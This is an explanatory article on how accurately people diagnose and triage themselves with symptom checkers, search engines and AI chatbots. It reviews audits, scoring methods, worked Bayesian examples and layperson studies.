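# How accurately people diagnose themselves with symptom checkers, search engines and AI chatbots

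## What is lay self-diagnosis and how is its accuracy scored?

Lay self-diagnosis is an attempt by someone without medical training to work out what is causing their symptoms, and what to do about them, without a clinician's guidance. People do this with search engines, online symptom checkers and, increasingly, AI chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) reports interviews with 48 Chinese adults who had used generative AI to diagnose themselves. They commonly used it before a doctor had made a diagnosis, to make sense of their situation, judge how serious the problem was and care for themselves in the meantime.

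Lay self-diagnosis covers two tasks, naming a likely condition and choosing a triage level. The triage level is how urgently and where to seek care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 25% said they use chatbots to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

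A person can name the wrong condition but choose the right triage level, or the reverse. Someone having a heart attack may mistake the pain for a panic attack but go to the emergency department anyway because it frightens them. Someone else may correctly conclude that they have pneumonia but stay in bed for a week while getting more and more breathless. Language models can also be better at one task than the other. When Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave three models the full text of ten cases, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of attempts but picked the right triage level in only 56.3%.

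Part of the reason is presumably that a condition's name does not determine its urgency. Someone having an asthma attack may need an inhaler or an ambulance, depending on how bad the attack is. Getting the triage level right matters more than getting the diagnosis right, because a clinician can correct a wrong diagnosis once the person reaches the right place.

### The tools and the people who use them

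A search engine takes a few words and returns a list of pages, and the layperson has to choose which to read and decide which description fits their symptoms. Ding and Wang, summarizing earlier research, say this information is often fragmented and inconsistent, and that severe or unlikely conditions sometimes appear first.

A symptom checker is an online tool that asks set questions about symptoms, mostly multiple-choice, and matches the answers against medical knowledge stored by its makers. It then returns possible conditions, advice on how urgently to seek care, or both.

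A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a conversational program built on a large language model. Users describe their symptoms in their own words, and the chatbot replies in prose and allows any number of follow-up questions. It has no fixed set of questions, so the information it receives depends on what the user thinks to type and whether the chatbot asks for the rest.

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organization, points out that many search engines now show AI-generated summaries of their results, so people may read a model's answer without looking for one. In KFF's poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, 68% had used a search engine for health information in the past year and 32% had used AI. When YouGov asked Americans where they turn first, 24% named a search engine and 8% named AI tools.

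Chatbot use is growing quickly, though. A later poll from May (KFF, 2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In the Pew survey, 34% of adults had ever used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons; the share was 44% among those under 30 and 17% among those aged 65 and over. KFF's earlier poll found that 27% of adults had used AI to look up symptoms or conditions and 16% to help decide whether to seek care. Both figures are within two points of Pew's, although the two organizations worded their questions differently.

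The companies' own counts are larger but less specific. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), a July product announcement, reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. The figure in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, from January, was over 230 million. These totals include people who want help with a lab result or a fitness routine, so the number trying to diagnose themselves must be smaller, but OpenAI does not report it separately. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) also gives a worldwide daily figure of more than 40 million, although some news reports have presented it as a count of American adults.

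User satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, so researchers have to measure accuracy some other way. In the Pew survey, 47% of people who used chatbots for health information rated the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% rated it somewhat helpful. But people at home have no correct answer to compare the advice with, and KFF found that only 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice followed up with a doctor or other provider.

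### What counts as a right answer

Most studies start from a vignette, a written patient case used as a test item. It might give the patient's age, the symptoms, how long they have lasted and any relevant history. Doctors then agree on a reference answer, often called the gold standard, for the condition, the triage level or both. In Bean and colleagues' study, three doctors revised the ten vignettes until they all agreed on the triage level, and four other doctors then listed the relevant conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of such cases or questions, with scoring rules, that researchers use to compare models.

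A reference answer of this kind is expert opinion. The vignette doesn't describe a real patient, so no later scan or blood test can prove the doctors wrong. This matters little for a stroke but more for deciding whether to see a doctor today or within the week, where competent doctors may differ.

Accuracy in identifying conditions is usually measured as top-1 or top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct condition is first on the tool's list or among the first three. If the reference answer is appendicitis and the tool lists gastroenteritis, appendicitis and kidney stones in that order, the case counts as wrong for top-1 and correct for top-3. Top-3 accuracy can never be lower than top-1 accuracy on the same cases, and it is a lenient measure because someone still has to pick the right condition out of the three. Bean and colleagues instead gave credit for naming any condition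 on the doctors' list, so their 94.9% is not comparable with another study's top-1 score.

For triage, accuracy is the share of cases in which the advice matches the reference level of urgency. Under-triage is advice less urgent than the reference, and over-triage is advice more urgent. Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022) write in *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* that under-triage puts the patient's health at risk, while over-triage leads to unnecessary use of health services and crowded emergency departments. The systematic review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* cites a study of three symptom checkers on abdominal pain in which 33% of results matched the physician's level of urgency, 39% were more serious and 30% were less serious (the published figures add up to 102%). An accuracy of 33% is a fair summary of that study, but it omits the more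 useful fact that over-triage and under-triage were similarly common.

Some researchers also report how often the advice was "safe", meaning right or too cautious. In the audit *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, 57.7% of triage advice was accurate and 82.6% was safe. Advice for a self-care case always counts as safe, because no less urgent level exists. The safe share therefore includes all 141 results for self-care cases, 72 of which were wrong. Without those 141 results, it falls to 230 of 308, or about 75%.

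### Who enters the symptoms

The same vignette can test quite different things, depending on who sits at the keyboard.

In an audit, researchers enter the cases into the tool themselves and score its answers. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) describes an audit in which a team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 scenarios, varied details such as the patient's gender and what relatives said about the symptoms, and generated nearly 1,000 responses from OpenAI's health product. An audit is cheap and easy to repeat, and it tests the tool alone. It also gives the tool one advantage, because the description entered is usually complete and comes from someone who knows which facts matter.

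Other researchers give laypeople the written case, ask them to imagine it is happening to them, let them use the tool and score their final decision. Bean and colleagues also did this, with 1,298 people in the UK. This design captures how people use the tool, including when they forget to mention a symptom or ignore a good suggestion. Adding a control group without the tool can also show whether the tool helped. The design is still somewhat artificial, because participants read about the pain instead of feeling it, and the vignette's writer has already chosen which symptoms are worth mentioning. A cheaper variant replaces the participants with a language model instructed to play the patient, but whether the model is a fair substitute for a person has to be tested.

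Studies of real patients come closest to real self-diagnosis. People enter their own symptoms, and the reference answer comes from a clinician who examines them or from what happens to them later. These studies are hard to run because true emergencies are rare, and a patient who stays at home and recovers may never get a reference answer. Waiting rooms are convenient places to recruit, but everyone there has already decided to seek care, and that decision is half of what the study is meant to measure.

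The same tool can therefore score high in an audit and low among users on the same cases, and both scores can be correct. Ding and Wang cite a systematic review's criticism that researchers have generally evaluated tools and laypeople separately, which leaves little evidence on how people use the tools' advice.

### Why one percentage cannot rank the tools

An example with invented numbers shows how far a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose 10 of 100 cases are emergencies that belong in hospital, the other 90 are not, and a tool can answer only "go to hospital" or "do not go". A tool that sends everyone has no under-triage, but its accuracy is 10%. A second tool that never sends anyone misses every emergency, yet its accuracy is 90%. A third sends 9 of the 10 emergencies to hospital and correctly keeps 63 of the other 90 patients away, which gives it an accuracy of 72%.

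| Invented tool | Emergencies sent to hospital | Other cases kept away | Accuracy, 10 emergencies in 100 | Accuracy, 50 emergencies in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends everyone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10% | 50% |
| Sends no one | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 90% | 50% |
| Sends some | 9 of 10 | 63 of 90 | 72% | 80% |

The tool that would let ten people come to serious harm scores higher on accuracy than the one that would let down a single person. The first tool's under-triage rate depends on the denominator. Its ten missed emergencies are 10% of all cases and 100% of the emergencies, and a paper or a headline may report either figure.

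The last column shows what happens when the researchers choose a different mix of cases. No tool has changed its behavior, yet the order has. The arithmetic is a weighted average:

$$\text{accuracy} = p \cdot s + (1 - p) \cdot t$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases that are emergencies, $s$ is the share of emergencies that the tool correctly identifies (its sensitivity) and $t$ is the share of non-emergencies that it correctly identifies (its specificity). For the third tool, $s$ is 0.9 and $t$ is 0.7, so its accuracy is 72% when $p$ is 0.1 and 80% when $p$ is 0.5. The people who write the vignettes set $p$, and they often include a far higher share of emergencies than a family doctor would normally see.

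Real results show the same effect. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* compared laypeople's triage on a traditional set of vignettes with their triage on a new set, designed to represent the cases people would actually use such tools for. Average accuracy was similar, at 60.9% on the traditional set and 62.4% on the new one. But accuracy on emergencies rose from 67.5% to 78.6%, while accuracy on self-care cases fell from 46.7% to 34.6%. So on the new set laypeople could score anywhere from about 35% to 79%, depending only on how many cases of each kind the researchers included.

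Difficulty also varies within a triage level. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* reports three vignettes that every symptom checker solved and one that none did. Within each triage level, how hard a vignette was for the checkers had little or no relation to how hard it was for people. Replacing a few vignettes could therefore move the checkers' score and people's score in opposite directions.

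Accuracy also depends on the number of answer options. Random guessing scores 50% on average with two options and 20% with the five that Bean and colleagues used. Merging neighboring levels can only raise a score, because right answers stay right and some answers that were one level off become right. Splitting levels has the opposite effect. Suppose the 90 non-emergencies in the invented example divide evenly into "see a doctor today", "book an appointment" and "look after yourself". If the tool that never sends anyone to hospital now always answers "look after yourself", its accuracy drops from 90% to 30% on the same 100 patients.

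A triage accuracy of 56% on a five-point scale may reflect better judgment than 65% on a choice between hospital and home, so a single percentage can't rank these tools. A fair comparison needs the same cases, answer options and kind of user, and must report missed emergencies separately from needless trips to hospital.

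## How do symptom checkers work, and what did audits of them find?

Few makers of symptom checkers explain how their tools reach an answer. Babylon Health, a British digital health company, published outlines of two versions of its symptom checker, one based on fixed rules and the other on probabilities.

*Sorting out symptoms* (2016) describes rule-based symptom checkers, which work much like flowcharts that link questions, answers, triggers and outcomes. Every question has at least two answers, always including an opt-out such as "none of these", and an answer can lead to a follow-up question, such as how bad the pain is. The program weighs the reported symptoms to reach an outcome. Red flags, symptoms that suggest serious illness, have their own outcomes.

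*A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that works with probabilities. In its knowledge base, medical experts linked diseases to symptoms and risk factors. The company took the base rates of diseases from epidemiological data where it could. It asked several independent experts to estimate how likely someone with a given disease is to have a given symptom, so a good part of the program's knowledge is doctors' educated guesses.

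### One question, worked through

Each time the user answers a question, the program updates the probability of every condition with Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid s) = \frac{P(c)\,P(s \mid c)}{\sum_{k} P(k)\,P(s \mid k)}$$

$P(c)$ is the probability of condition $c$ before the answer, $P(s \mid c)$ is the share of people with that condition who have symptom $s$, and the sum runs over all the conditions the tool is considering. Suppose an adult reports chest pain, only three conditions are possible, and the tool asks whether the person is sweating. The numbers in this example are invented.

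| Condition | Before the question | Share who sweat | After "yes" | After "no" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acid reflux | 70% | 10% | 64% | 71% |
| Strained chest muscle | 25% | 4% | 9% | 27% |
| Heart attack | 5% | 60% | 27% | 2% |

The values in the "yes" column, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.03, are the products of the two columns before it. They add up to 0.11, and 0.03 divided by 0.11 is 27%. The results become the starting point for the next question.

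The tool then ranks the conditions, and acid reflux still comes first. Babylon's program shows only the conditions that pass thresholds combining probability and severity. Lower thresholds produce longer lists, which include the right condition more often but also include more wrong ones.

The program also has to choose what to ask next, and Babylon's looks for the question that provides the most information. *MedKGI* (2025), a more recent design for diagnostic conversations, does this with a standard measure called information gain. Uncertainty, in bits, is

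$$H = -\sum_{c} P(c)\log_2 P(c)$$

and the information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer lowers $H$. In the example, $H$ starts at 1.08 bits and the sweating question lowers it by only 0.06 on average, mostly because nearly nine in ten people would say no. Now take a different question, whether pressing on the sore spot hurts. If 5% of people with reflux, 80% of those with a strained muscle and 10% of those with a heart attack would say yes, the gain is 0.39 bits. A tool that cared only about information would ask about pressing first, although the sweating question is much better at revealing a heart attack.

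### How the tool decides on urgency

Triage needs more than a list of conditions ranked by probability, because an unlikely condition may be fatal. Babylon's program therefore combines the probability of each disease with the harm it could do under each possible triage decision. It recommends the decision with the lowest expected harm, with a penalty for over-triage.

Suppose that staying at home with a heart attack causes 100 points of harm and a needless ambulance causes 10. Before the sweating question, the expected harm is 5 points for staying at home and 9.5 for the ambulance. After a "yes", it is about 27 points for staying at home and 7 for the ambulance, so the program would now recommend an ambulance even though acid reflux is still at the top of its list.

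Babylon added fixed rules on top of this calculation, so certain combinations of red-flag symptoms lead to a set triage level whatever their cause. The program has six levels, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

Many products are simpler. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) mention one, Healthy Children, that only presents descriptions of common diagnoses and advice for a single complaint. They still included it in their audit because earlier researchers had counted it as a symptom checker.

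### The 2015 Harvard audit

In the first systematic audit, *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (2015), Semigran, Linder and colleagues at Harvard ran 45 vignettes through 23 free English-language checkers. Fifteen vignettes were emergencies, such as a blood clot in the lung, fifteen were non-emergencies, such as a middle-ear infection, and fifteen were suitable for self-care, such as a viral cold. According to *BMJ*, Comstock's news report on the audit, 11 of the checkers gave both diagnoses and triage advice, eight gave only diagnoses and four only triage advice.

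The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of 770 tests (95% confidence interval 31% to 37%), in the top three in 51%, and in the top 20 in 58% (55% to 62%). Users therefore had little to gain from reading past the first three conditions.

Triage advice was right in 57% of 532 tests (52% to 61%). It was right for 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergencies and 33% of self-care cases, so the checkers often recommended professional care when none was needed. Several checkers could not recommend self-care, and one, iTriage, recommended emergency care every time. In Schmieding and colleagues' reanalysis, the 11 checkers that could give all three levels of advice were right for about 46% of self-care cases and 79% of emergencies.

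Accuracy also varied widely between products. Triage accuracy ranged from 33% for the worst checker to 78% for the best. DocResponse named the correct diagnosis first in 50% of its tests, and a tool called Isabel listed it among its top 20 in 84%.

Whether 34% is bad depends on the alternative, as Semigran's team wrote. In a 2016 follow-up, doctors named the right diagnosis first in 72.1% of the same vignettes. Razzaki and colleagues object that the follow-up didn't properly test how doctors or checkers gather information from a patient. The objection comes from a company that sells a checker, but it is fair, because gathering that information is half of a checker's job.

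### An Australian audit and a comparison with doctors

Five years later, diagnostic accuracy had hardly changed. Hill, Sim and Mills (2020), in *The quality of diagnosis and triage advice*, tested 36 checkers available in Australia on 48 vignettes, 30 of them adapted from the Harvard set. The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 36% of tests and in the top ten in 58%. Their triage advice was right 49% of the time overall, and 63% of the time for emergencies, 56% for urgent cases, 30% for non-urgent cases and 40% for self-care. The triage figures can't be compared directly with Harvard's because Hill's team used four levels instead of three.

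The checkers listed the correct condition first in 42% of tests when it was common and 4% when it was uncommon. We would expect roughly this pattern from a program that starts with how common each condition is, and some tools may not have included the rarer conditions at all. One checker found no possible causes for chest pain with sweating and breathlessness, a classic description of a heart attack. When the tester entered only "chest pain", the same tool suggested 51 conditions, with heart attack second.

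*How accurate are digital symptom assessment apps* (Gilbert, Mehl and colleagues, 2020) compared eight apps with seven British general practitioners (GPs) on 200 new vignettes. Doctors typed the cases into the apps, and the GPs held telephone interviews with another doctor who played the patient. This addresses the complaint about the earlier comparison, because the GPs also had to ask for the information.

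| | Cases with any condition suggested | Correct condition in top three | "Safe" triage advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPs (average) | – | 82.1% | 97.0% |
| Ada | 99.0% | 70.5% | 97.0% |
| Buoy | 88.5% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| K Health | 74.5% | 36.0% | 81.3% |
| Mediktor | 80.5% | 36.0% | 87.3% |
| WebMD | 93.0% | 35.5% | – |
| Babylon | 51.5% | 32.0% | 95.1% |
| Symptomate | 61.5% | 27.5% | 97.8% |
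| Your.MD | 64.5% | 23.5% | 92.6% |

The top-three column counts a case as wrong if the app suggested nothing. Some apps didn't accept children or pregnant users, some didn't recognize the symptom, and others gave no conditions when the symptoms were severe. Babylon suggested conditions for about half the cases, which works out to having the right one in its top three in 62% of those. Ada's equivalent figure is 71%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 38 points to 9. Which figure is more useful depends on the user, since an app that excludes toddlers is a problem for the parent of a sick toddler but not for a 30-year-old checking their own symptoms.

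The triage column is less reassuring than it looks because Gilbert and colleagues counted advice as safe even if it was one level less urgent than the reference answer. An app could tell someone who belonged in the emergency department to "see a GP within four hours", and that advice would still count as safe. The column also leaves out every case in which the app gave no triage advice.

### What changed in five years

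In 2020 Schmieding and colleagues repeated the Harvard audit with the same 45 vignettes and reference answers on 22 checkers that gave triage advice. Median triage accuracy was 55.8%, close to the 59.1% found in 2015, but the balance between overestimating and underestimating urgency had shifted.

Among checkers that could give all three levels of advice, the share of emergencies sent to emergency care fell from 79% in 2015 to 57% in 2020. The share of self-care cases sent to emergency care also fell, from 18% to 3%. In 2015 these checkers recommended care that was too urgent 2.8 times as often as care that was not urgent enough, but by 2020 the two errors were almost equally common. Accuracy on self-care cases stayed at about 46%.

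The change seems to reflect a higher threshold for calling a case an emergency more than a difference in skill. The median checker correctly judged whether a case was an emergency 79% of the time in 2015 and 80% in 2020. But by 2020 it was less likely to classify a case as an emergency, perhaps because makers had heard complaints that their tools sent too many people to hospital. As a result, the typical checker missed nearly half of the emergencies.

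There are reasons to doubt the comparison, though some are weak. Only eight of the 15 triage tools from the first audit were still available, and their median accuracy rose slightly, from 55.9% to 58.3%, so turnover in the market may explain the small fall in overall accuracy. A single research assistant, who was not a native English speaker, entered all the cases. Where an app attached different triage levels to different diagnoses, the researchers used the level for the first diagnosis, while the Harvard team had used the most urgent one. That change would tend to lower the measured urgency, but it affected only three apps, and two of those never recommended self-care and so weren't in the comparison of errors above. Hill's data also show a difference in the same direction, with the median checker catching 61.5% of emergencies, against 85.7% in the 2015 data.

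The median checker named the correct condition first in 45.5% of cases, up from 35.5%, and six of the seven diagnostic tools in both audits scored higher the second time. Some or all of this gain may have come from developers tuning their products on the vignettes, which had been public for five years. In Hill's audit, which included 18 new cases, the median was 34.3%.

Even when a checker put the correct diagnosis first, its triage advice was wrong in 38% of cases in both 2015 and 2020. Over-triage accounted for nine in ten of these errors in 2015 but only about half in 2020. Schmieding and colleagues suggest that developers may assign the wrong urgency to a condition, or one that suits another country's health system. They doubt that national differences explain all of the errors, because countries mostly agree on what an emergency is.

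*The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies covering 48 checkers. The correct diagnosis came first in 19% to 37.9% of cases, depending on the study, and triage accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 90.1%. The 90.1% is based on Gilbert's generous "safe" measure. Without it, the range is 48.8% to 66.7%, with the highest figure coming from a study of eye conditions.

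In that eye study, WebMD triaged 39% of emergencies correctly and 88% of the other cases, the opposite of the pattern at Harvard. One score is also not enough to judge a product, because results vary widely between studies. Across eight studies, WebMD named the right diagnosis first in 3% to 53% of cases, with the lowest rate in patients with hepatitis C and the highest in the Australian audit. Even the three audits with general medical cases found rates of 21%, 36% and 53%. Wallace and colleagues judged six of the ten studies to have a high risk of bias in at least one respect.

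### Doctors disagree about the right answers

All these scores depend on the reference answers. In the Harvard audit, two physicians rated each case independently and then discussed their disagreements, and most later studies have copied this procedure, according to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026).

In *What is the suitability of clinical vignettes*, El-Osta, Webber and colleagues (2022) at Imperial College London tested how stable such answers are. They took 139 vignettes with reference answers from the Royal College of General Practitioners, the professional body for British family doctors, and gave the cases, without the answers, to three other GPs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.66 for self-care, 0.44 for urgent care and 0.24 for primary care. For the most likely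 diagnosis, it was 0.35.

The College had marked 32 of the 139 cases as needing urgent care. The three GPs marked 45, 38 and 83, partly because they had to base their triage on the most severe condition they suspected, while the College had used the most likely one. But the GPs all had the same instruction, and one of them still marked more than twice as many urgent cases as another.

El-Osta and colleagues then scored one checker, Healthily, against the College's answers and against a combined set that drew on both groups of doctors. Its triage accuracy was 43.3% with the first set and 61.9% with the second, while its diagnostic accuracy rose only from 37.4% to 41.2%. The triage increase is probably overstated, because the published results list 127 missing triage recommendations under the first set and 14 under the second, and changing the answers shouldn't change how often the tool gave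 no recommendation. If the missing results are left out, triage accuracy rises from 56% to 63%, which is still a bigger difference than the one between the 2015 and 2020 medians for triage.

Babylon's researchers found the same disagreement when they asked three doctors to judge the program's lists of conditions. One doctor rated 83% of the lists "okay" or better, while the other two rated 53% and 52% that highly.

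With reference answers this unstable, small differences between checkers mean little, and so do small changes from year to year.

### Who types, and who pays

Gilbert and colleagues had doctors type in the cases because laypeople enter vignettes less reliably. This makes the comparison between apps more consistent but probably overstates how accurate they all are. Hill's team had one investigator, who already knew the cases, enter everything. At Imperial, six people without medical training entered the same vignettes into the same tool, and the triage advice they received agreed moderately overall (kappa 0.48) and less for urgent cases (0.29). When a tool asks something the vignette doesn't cover, testers have to guess or follow blanket assumptions, whereas a patient could answer.

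Companies that make symptom checkers fund a fair amount of this research. Ada Health paid for Gilbert's study, in which Ada came first, and all but one of the authors had ties to the company. Two of its employees helped write the vignettes, and four of the seven GPs had once worked for its telehealth service. As precautions, outside doctors reviewed the cases and set the reference answers, and the doctors who matched suggestions to those answers didn't know which app had made each suggestion. Ada also did well in Schmieding's audit, where it was one of only four checkers out of 22 that beat the typical layperson at telling emergencies from other cases.

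The choice of cases and scoring rules can greatly affect a symptom checker's measured accuracy. In Babylon's own study, Razzaki and colleagues reported that the program listed the correct condition in 80.0% of 100 cases, close to the doctors' average of 83.9%. In the study that Ada funded, Babylon's program scored 32.0%. Each company used a defensible method that produced a flattering result for its own program. Babylon's researchers used only conditions that their program covered and gave credit for a correct answer anywhere on the list. Ada's counted only the top three answers and treated every unanswered case as a miss.

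Other makers have also funded or run tests. Healthily funded the Imperial study but had no role in its design or analysis. Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues (2024), all at the Qatari company Avey, wrote 400 vignettes to compare six checkers in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (Sutaria, Devakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested Ada, Babylon, Symptomate, Healthily and four primary care doctors on 51 vignettes. The checkers recognized 76.9% of the emergencies and the doctors 85.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the checkers, Ada recognized 92.9% and Babylon 52.0%. The checkers correctly kept 83.3% of the other cases out of the emergency department, compared with 91.9% for the doctors.

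For those less urgent cases, the researchers also counted how many of 77 relevant red flags each checker or doctor asked about. The doctors covered 71.8% of them and the checkers 36.9%. Sutaria and colleagues think the tools may look for the most probable cause, while doctors also try to rule out the worst one. The chest-pain example above shows how that could happen, because the most informative question may not be the one that detects the dangerous condition.

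The number of questions a checker asks also affects how many red flags it covers. Healthily asked roughly 39 questions per case on a subset of the vignettes and covered 60.4% of the red flags, the most of the four checkers. Symptomate asked roughly 17 and covered 17.5%. One study author is affiliated with Healthily, but a tool that asks twice as many questions could be expected to cover more. A real user might give up before answering them all. Coverage also varied with the tester. Ada asked about 14 of the 77 red flags when one layperson entered the cases and 27 when another did.

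The study appeared in October 2025, but the testers entered the cases between August and December 2022, so its results describe software that was already about three years old. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, also from 2025, tested one checker on harder cases, real ones reported to the authorities because the original triage went wrong. The checker chose the right triage level in 91% of them. That is far above the usual average, but it is the result for a single product on its own set of cases. The same paper cites a review in which triage accuracy varied more among symptom checkers than among language models or laypeople.

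Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues reviewed the field in *Symptom checkers* (September 2026) and still found limited accuracy and a high risk of bias. They do not think vignettes or patients recruited in clinics are enough to measure how accurate a checker is at home. To do that, researchers would have to recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms, and any care they seek, as new episodes occur.

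## How well do people diagnose themselves with a search engine or unaided?

A symptom checker is only worth using if it does better than the person would alone. Schmieding and colleagues compared the two in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* (2021). They rewrote the 45 vignettes from the Harvard audit in plain English ("rhinorrhea" became "runny nose") and asked 91 US adults without medical training to choose emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care for each. Participants had no tool, and they earned a bonus if they got at least 58% right, the checkers' average.

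| Triage accuracy | Laypeople | All 15 checkers | Without four that never recommended self-care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergencies | 67.5% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| Non-emergencies | 68.4% | 58.5% | 61.6% |
| Self-care cases | 46.7% | 30.6% | 41.8% |
| All cases | 60.9% | 58.0% | 61.6% |

Laypeople and symptom checkers performed almost equally well overall, but they made different mistakes. Laypeople missed about a third of the emergencies and the checkers about a fifth. The checkers, though, sent 25% of self-care cases to emergency care, compared with only 4% for laypeople. They therefore caught more emergencies partly because they recommended emergency care so readily.

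Five of the 15 symptom checkers did better than most participants on the same cases, while each of the other ten did worse than most participants. No participant beat the best checker, Harvard Medical School's Family Health Guide, which got 80% right but was no longer online when the comparison was published.

The typical participant finished the survey in about 20 minutes, or less than half a minute per case. People worried about their own chest pain would presumably think for longer, but they might not think more clearly.

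### Confident mistakes

Kopka and colleagues reanalyzed the same answers as two separate decisions: whether a case was an emergency, and whether it required seeing a professional at all. Laypeople correctly ruled out an emergency in 89.6% of non-emergency cases but missed a third of emergencies. They recognized 90.5% of the cases that needed a professional but fewer than half of those that did not. So people were too cautious about minor complaints and not cautious enough about emergencies. Men missed 38% of emergencies and women 24%.

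Participants said they felt rather or very certain about 79% of their wrong answers. They were right more often when certain (62.5%) than when uncertain (52.9%). But someone who feels sure is unlikely to look for advice, so even a perfect tool would go unused in many cases where it could help.

People also judge differently when the cases come from patients instead of doctors. For *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, researchers took 45 cases from a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms and ask doctors for advice. They gave these to 202 laypeople, with the patients' wording almost unchanged. Decisions on these cases were more accurate and safer than decisions on the Harvard cases, and a larger share of the mistakes were over-triage.

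### Five thousand people search the internet

In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) tested how much searching the internet helps people assess symptoms. In April 2019 they gave each of 5,000 US adults one of 48 short case vignettes and asked them to imagine it happening to a close family member. Participants listed the three most likely conditions, chose one of four triage levels and rated their anxiety on a five-point scale. They then searched the internet in any way they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

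Before searching, 49.8% of participants had the correct condition among their three diagnoses. Afterwards 54.0% did, a gain of 4.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.3). Triage accuracy was 74.5% before and 74.1% after. Average anxiety stayed at 3.3 out of 5 and confidence at 3.8. Working without the internet, 21 primary care doctors got 95.7% of the diagnoses and 91.2% of the triage levels right, so the cases were not obscure.

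The gain in diagnosis was small because some people switched from right answers to wrong ones. After searching, 478 people corrected a wrong diagnosis, about one in five of those who started out wrong. Another 268 replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one, about one in nine of those who started out right. For triage, 311 people improved and 329 got worse, so there was almost no net change.

Levine and Mehrotra report that 85% of participants kept their original diagnosis, and they suggest that people may search for support for what they already believe. That is plausible, but the 85% figure is probably too high. The 746 people they count as having changed their diagnosis are exactly the 478 and the 268 who switched between a right and a wrong answer, so anyone who swapped one wrong answer for another seems to be counted as having kept their diagnosis.

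The triage scoring was also lenient. The main analysis merged needing care immediately with needing it the same day, because doctors were inconsistent about which cases belonged in each level, and it merged "within a week" with self-care. Someone who would see a doctor "within a day" about a heart attack therefore counts as correct. On this scale, people triaged 87.0% of emergencies correctly before searching, which is not comparable with the 67.5% in the table above.

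Even so, people were far better at recognizing emergencies than at diagnosing them. They listed the right condition for only 40.4% of the emergencies. For self-care cases, diagnosis and triage were about equally accurate, at 67.4% and 69.3%. Experience of illness seems to help with diagnosis. After adjustment for other characteristics, people in poor health did 16 points better at diagnosis than people in excellent health, while education made no clear difference.

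The experiment had no control group that answered twice without searching, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again. In *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 300 patients with new, low-urgency symptoms in two Baltimore emergency departments to use Google, to use Google without its special health features, or, as a control, not to search. Each patient then listed three possible diagnoses, as did their clinician. At least two of the three matched for 27.0% of patients who used ordinary Google, 28.3% of those who used it without the health features and 23.8% of those who did not search.

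Chance could easily explain differences of that size, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. It was also a weak test of searching, because patients searched for a median of under four minutes and about half of the no-search group had looked up their symptoms before arriving. People who rely on their own judgment alone are hard to find, so a more realistic comparison for a new tool is whatever people would otherwise do. Bean and colleagues' chatbot trial made this comparison, and most of its control group used a search engine or their own knowledge.

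### How search can mislead

Search results depend on the words people type, which often include a guess at the diagnosis. Someone who suspects a migraine and types "migraine symptoms" gets pages about migraine, and the description may fit well enough that they stop searching. Someone who types only "headache" avoids this problem but leaves out their age, how long the pain has lasted and everything else a doctor would ask about. Small differences in wording can also matter. During Martin and colleagues' trial, typing "chest pain" brought up Google's physician-reviewed information, but "my chest has been hurting for 2 weeks" did not. Google has since fixed this.

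Search results can also make rare diseases look common. In *Cyberchondria*, White and Horvitz (2009) of Microsoft Research picked two common harmless explanations and one serious one for each of three symptoms, then counted how often each explanation appeared alongside the symptom. The table gives the serious explanation's share of those mentions.

| Symptom and serious cause | Sample of 40 million web pages | Top ten web search results | Top ten results on a health site |
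| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headache, brain tumor | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches, ALS (a fatal nerve disease) | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain, heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

About one American in 10,000 develops a brain tumor in a given year, while headaches are extremely common, so even 3% is far too high an estimate of the risk. A symptom checker of the kind Babylon described starts from how common each disease is, whereas a search engine ranks pages, so a reader who treats its ranking as a list of probabilities will be badly wrong. The sample was tiny, though, with one query per symptom on Microsoft's own search engine as it was then.

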